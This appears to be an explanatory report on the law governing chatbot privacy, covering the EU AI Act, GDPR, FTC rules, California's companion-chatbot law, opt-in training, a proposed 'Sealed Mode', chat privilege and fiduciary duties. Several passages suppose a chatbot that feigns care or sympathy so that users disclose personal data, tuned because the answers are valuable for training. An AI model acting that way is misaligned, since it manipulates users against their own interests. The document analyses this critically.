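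The EU AI Act adds two rules about how a chatbot behaves. The first, Article 5, has banned certain kinds of manipulation since February 2025. It applies only when a technique is purposefully manipulative or deceptive, seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that extracts someone's age and hobbies by pretending to care would probably escape the ban, because the harm is too small. A chatbot that gets details by falsely promising confidentiality and then passes them to an employer might be banned.

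Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. This protects people from one kind of deception, but they still don't learn where the information they disclose goes. Knowing that they are talking to an AI could even make them more open, since the people who believed that only a computer was interviewing them were less afraid of being judged.

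In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot the EU designated for its tougher rules on very large online services, according to Digital Journal's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The extra duties start four months after the EU notifies the company, so around the end of December. They include assessing and reducing the risks the service creates for fundamental rights, such as privacy.

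### Can a warning shift responsibility to the user?

Some companies tell users not to type anything confidential. In its May 2024 *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce*, the EDPB addressed a related defence, writing that "controllers should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects" (quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*). A controller is the organisation that decides how and why to use personal data, and a data subject is the person the data is about.

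Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* reports that a company cannot make users responsible for what they type by adding a clause to its terms. The EDPB's taskforce reasons that people are bound to type personal data into a chatbot that anyone can use, so OpenAI remains responsible for that data and should not argue that its rules prohibited people from entering it.

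The taskforce's report gave preliminary views that do not bind regulators in their own investigations, so the law firm William Fry goes slightly too far in reading it as essentially prohibiting such clauses. But the GDPR itself makes the controller responsible for complying. According to Europrivacy, the EDPB has since taken the same position on smart glasses, whose makers cannot transfer their obligations to the wearer either.

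These passages are about contract terms and forbidden inputs, and don't criticise warnings as such. Christakis extends the reasoning to warnings like the one in Gemini, which he praises for its candour but considers only a minimum. That seems right. Telling people that a reviewer may read their chats is useful and can change how much they disclose, but Google is still just as responsible for lawfully handling whatever they type after seeing the message.

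### What US law requires

The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive and unfair business practices. A company that promised not to train on chats and then did so would be deceiving its users. King and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made three companies delete personal data they had used to train AI, along with the algorithms they had built from it. As of 2025, the FTC had taken no action against a large chatbot developer over privacy.

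A practice can also be unfair without being deceptive if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The company can argue that users could have avoided the injury by changing a setting or typing less. The FTC can reply that nobody can reasonably avoid a risk they can't see. Research on what users misunderstand would support the FTC's argument, while a clear and easy opt-out would support the company's.

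In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet, xAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they earn money from engagement, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC uses such orders to gather facts, without accusing anyone of breaking the law. If it publishes what it learns, the public could get its first reliable figures on some of these practices.

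State law fills some of the gap, but King and colleagues note that even California's general privacy law does not prohibit companies from collecting personal data.

California also has a law on companion chatbots, whose full text is in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for things like customer service or technical help. Operators must:

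- tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives companies a stronger reason to comply than a regulator with few staff might. But the law does not limit training, storage or advertising. Its only rule about users' personal information bars operators from including it in the annual reports they must send to the state's suicide prevention office from July 2027.

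Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that California added further protections for children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. Shorter sessions may reduce how much a child discloses, but the limits apply equally to careful and careless providers.

### Changing the training settings

The easiest of the main proposals to implement is separating chat history from training. Christakis recommends that companies let users keep their past conversations without allowing training on them, and that the training choice not affect how long the company stores data. ChatGPT already lets people turn off training and keep their history, so the change is practical. Christakis also wants companies to stop treating a thumbs up or down as permission to train on a conversation that the user had excluded.

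This would make refusing easier, but people would still have to refuse. Courts and hackers could also still get at the stored history, and users might keep more of it if they no longer had to choose between history and privacy.

Training only on data from users who opt in would protect people who never open the settings. Companies object that they would lose valuable data. Anthropic's history weakens this objection, since it built competitive models before September 2025, when the only consumer chats it trained on were those that came with feedback. But it then changed its policy, presumably because it expected more data to help.

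The largest companies might have enough volunteers. If 2% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users agreed, OpenAI could learn from 24 million people. A bigger problem is that volunteers may differ from other users. If people with stigmatised illnesses rarely agreed, the model could become worse at helping them. Smaller companies would also have fewer volunteers, which could strengthen the largest companies' position.

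A rule requiring an opt-in for training would have to cover the layout of the question as well as the default, because the experiments on cookie banners showed that extra clicks can move people towards whichever option the company prefers. Even a perfect opt-in would not affect human review or long storage, which probably matter more to the bus driver than training does.

### Sealed Mode

Christakis's main proposal deals with all of these together, but only for sensitive topics. A provider would offer a clearly labelled section of its service, such as one for health and wellbeing, with stricter rules:

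- The company doesn't train on these conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions.
- It shows no ads there and doesn't use the conversations to choose ads elsewhere.
- It deletes conversations quickly by default.
- Staff don't read random samples. They see a conversation only if it meets strict criteria, and the system logs every access.
- If the user agrees, the chatbot keeps a health profile of things like medications and allergies, which the user can view and delete and which the rest of the service can't use.

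Where possible, encryption and secure hardware would enforce the rules, so users would not have to rely on promises. Temporary chats lack most of these limits on access, and they can't keep a record of a patient's medication from one week to the next.

The obvious objection to a sealed section is that nobody would monitor it for abuse, so it would also appeal to criminals. Christakis answers that it could refuse requests unrelated to health, run automatic checks for dangers such as an imminent threat of self-harm, and pass the most serious cases to a person. These measures would help, but people can disguise a dangerous request as a medical one, since a question about the lethal dose of a drug may come from a worried parent or from someone planning to poison another person.

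Sealing a conversation also conflicts with letting staff see it in an emergency. If the company can open a conversation when its criteria are met, a court may be able to order it to do so, and a dishonest employee may find a way to open it. If nobody can open it, no human can review a threat. A system could release only the text that an automatic check has flagged, but then the protection depends on how accurate that check is.

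Limiting the sealed section to health questions may be an even bigger problem. The bus driver wants to know what is causing her blackouts, whether she must tell her employer, and whether she could lose her job. She would have to ask the last two questions in the ordinary chatbot. She would also have to choose the sealed section before typing, and the people who most need it may not know that ordinary chats are less private. Having the ordinary chatbot suggest the switch would help with later messages, but her first one would already be on the server.

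Christakis acknowledges that such protections may cost money, slow answers or remove features, and that his recommendations need testing. He leaves open whether companies should certify themselves, follow a technical standard or obtain a seal from regulators, but insists on some independent check. Otherwise, a careless company could use the label as easily as a careful one. An independently checked Sealed Mode could improve calibration as well as safety, because users would have a simple and reliable sign of which places are safer.

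### A privilege for AI conversations

Leaders of AI companies have suggested a legal privilege for some conversations with chatbots, like the one for conversations between lawyers and clients. The argument is that people ask chatbots for the same help they would ask of a professional, often because they can't afford one. If they fear that their questions will be used against them, they may not ask. Storing conversations for less time can't fully replace a privilege, because a court can order a company to stop deleting them.

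A privilege, however, also hides evidence from people who may have a good claim to it. If the bus driver crashed, for example, the injured children would lose the best proof that she knew of the danger. Courts accept a similar loss with lawyers partly because the legal system depends on clients being frank with them, and because lawyers are subject to professional discipline. The loss is much harder to justify for every conversation with a general-purpose AI assistant. A narrower privilege, such as one for people preparing their own lawsuits, would hide less evidence.

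Legal privilege would also protect chats only from being demanded as evidence. The company could still read them, train on them or leak them. Christakis argues that companies can't credibly ask courts to treat chats as confidential while reusing those chats. Privilege could also worsen calibration, because users might take "privileged" to mean "private" and tell the company more than before.

### Duties of loyalty

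Unlike doctors and lawyers, chatbot companies have no general duty to keep their users' secrets or put their users' interests ahead of their own. As Christakis notes, King told a congressional subcommittee in November 2025 that general-purpose chatbots have "no fiduciary or professional responsibility" to put users' wellbeing above the business model.

Legal scholars proposed filling this gap before ChatGPT existed. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies should count as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them.

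An enforceable duty on companies to deserve the trust they invite would be particularly useful against designs that no legislator has thought of yet. It would also make a chatbot's warmth better evidence that the company behind it is careful. At present a careless company can make its chatbot as warm as a careful one can, but the duty would make doing so riskier for careless companies.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019. Directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and a company that earns money from users' data has interests that conflict with its users' interests every day. Doctors face such conflicts with their patients too, but they don't usually earn most of their income from them. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty of loyalty would make companies look trustworthy without changing their business model. Richards and Hartzog's version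 is more demanding, but courts would still have to decide what loyalty means for a free service funded by ads.

Loyalty also doesn't settle what a company should do when a user endangers someone else. Keeping the bus driver's secret protects her job but puts children at risk. Doctors have rules, developed over decades, about when they may or must break confidentiality. Chatbot companies would need their own rules, which would have to work for more than a billion people they have never met.

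### Applying the rules to a follow-up question

Suppose the bus driver asks a general-purpose assistant about her blackouts. It says this must be frightening and asks whether she takes any medication. She names her antidepressant. The service clearly identifies itself as AI, and its privacy policy accurately says that the company trains on chats. She could opt out of this but has never opened the settings. The table assumes that the European rules apply if she lives in the EU and the American ones if she lives in California.

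| Duty | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is a machine (AI Act, California) | Clearly met | The service identifies itself as AI |
| Don't deceive consumers (FTC Act) | Clearly met | The policy is accurate and the assistant promised no confidentiality |
| Ask only for what the advice needs (GDPR) | Clearly met | The drug could be causing the blackouts |
| Use health data only with explicit consent or another exception (GDPR) | Training may breach it | Leaving a setting unchanged is not explicit consent |
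| Treat data fairly and protect them by default (GDPR) | Training may breach it | She answered to get advice, and training on her answer isn't needed to give it |
| Don't manipulate people into harmful decisions (AI Act) | Untested, probably met | The question is relevant, and harm from training is unlikely |
| Don't cause unfair injury (FTC Act) | Untested | It is unclear whether the injury is substantial or reasonably avoidable |
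| Maintain a self-harm protocol (California) | Untested whether it applies | A general assistant may or may not count as a companion |

The most likely breach is training on her health data. Explicit consent has to cover the specific use, and she typed the name of the drug to answer a question about her symptoms, which weakens any argument by the company that she was consenting to training. Consent is also in doubt, though less so, for the advice itself, because the company processes health data to answer her and it is not settled whether sending a message counts as explicit consent to that. Briefly asking for consent before the first health question would be legally safer, but it might discourage people who need help.

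The company could instead say that it filters out health data before training. That would be a safeguard, but filters make mistakes. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week and a fifth of these contained health information, a filter that caught 95% of them would still miss about 12 million. Regulators would have to decide whether that is good enough, and the answer might depend on how well the company could remove names and other identifying details from the conversations it missed.

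The supportive manner is harder to fault. Sympathy made people in the experiments less wary, but here it accompanies a question that a good doctor would also ask. The legal position would change if the company had tuned the assistant to ask personal questions because the answers were valuable for training. The question could then go beyond what the assistant needs to know to give advice, and the sympathy would start to look like a way to get data. An outsider couldn't tell the difference from the conversation alone, so a regulator would need the company's internal records of what it rewarded the model for.

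The assistant's question about medication causes none of the likely breaches. If the company excluded her conversation from training unless she explicitly agreed, the assistant could still ask the same question and give the same advice.
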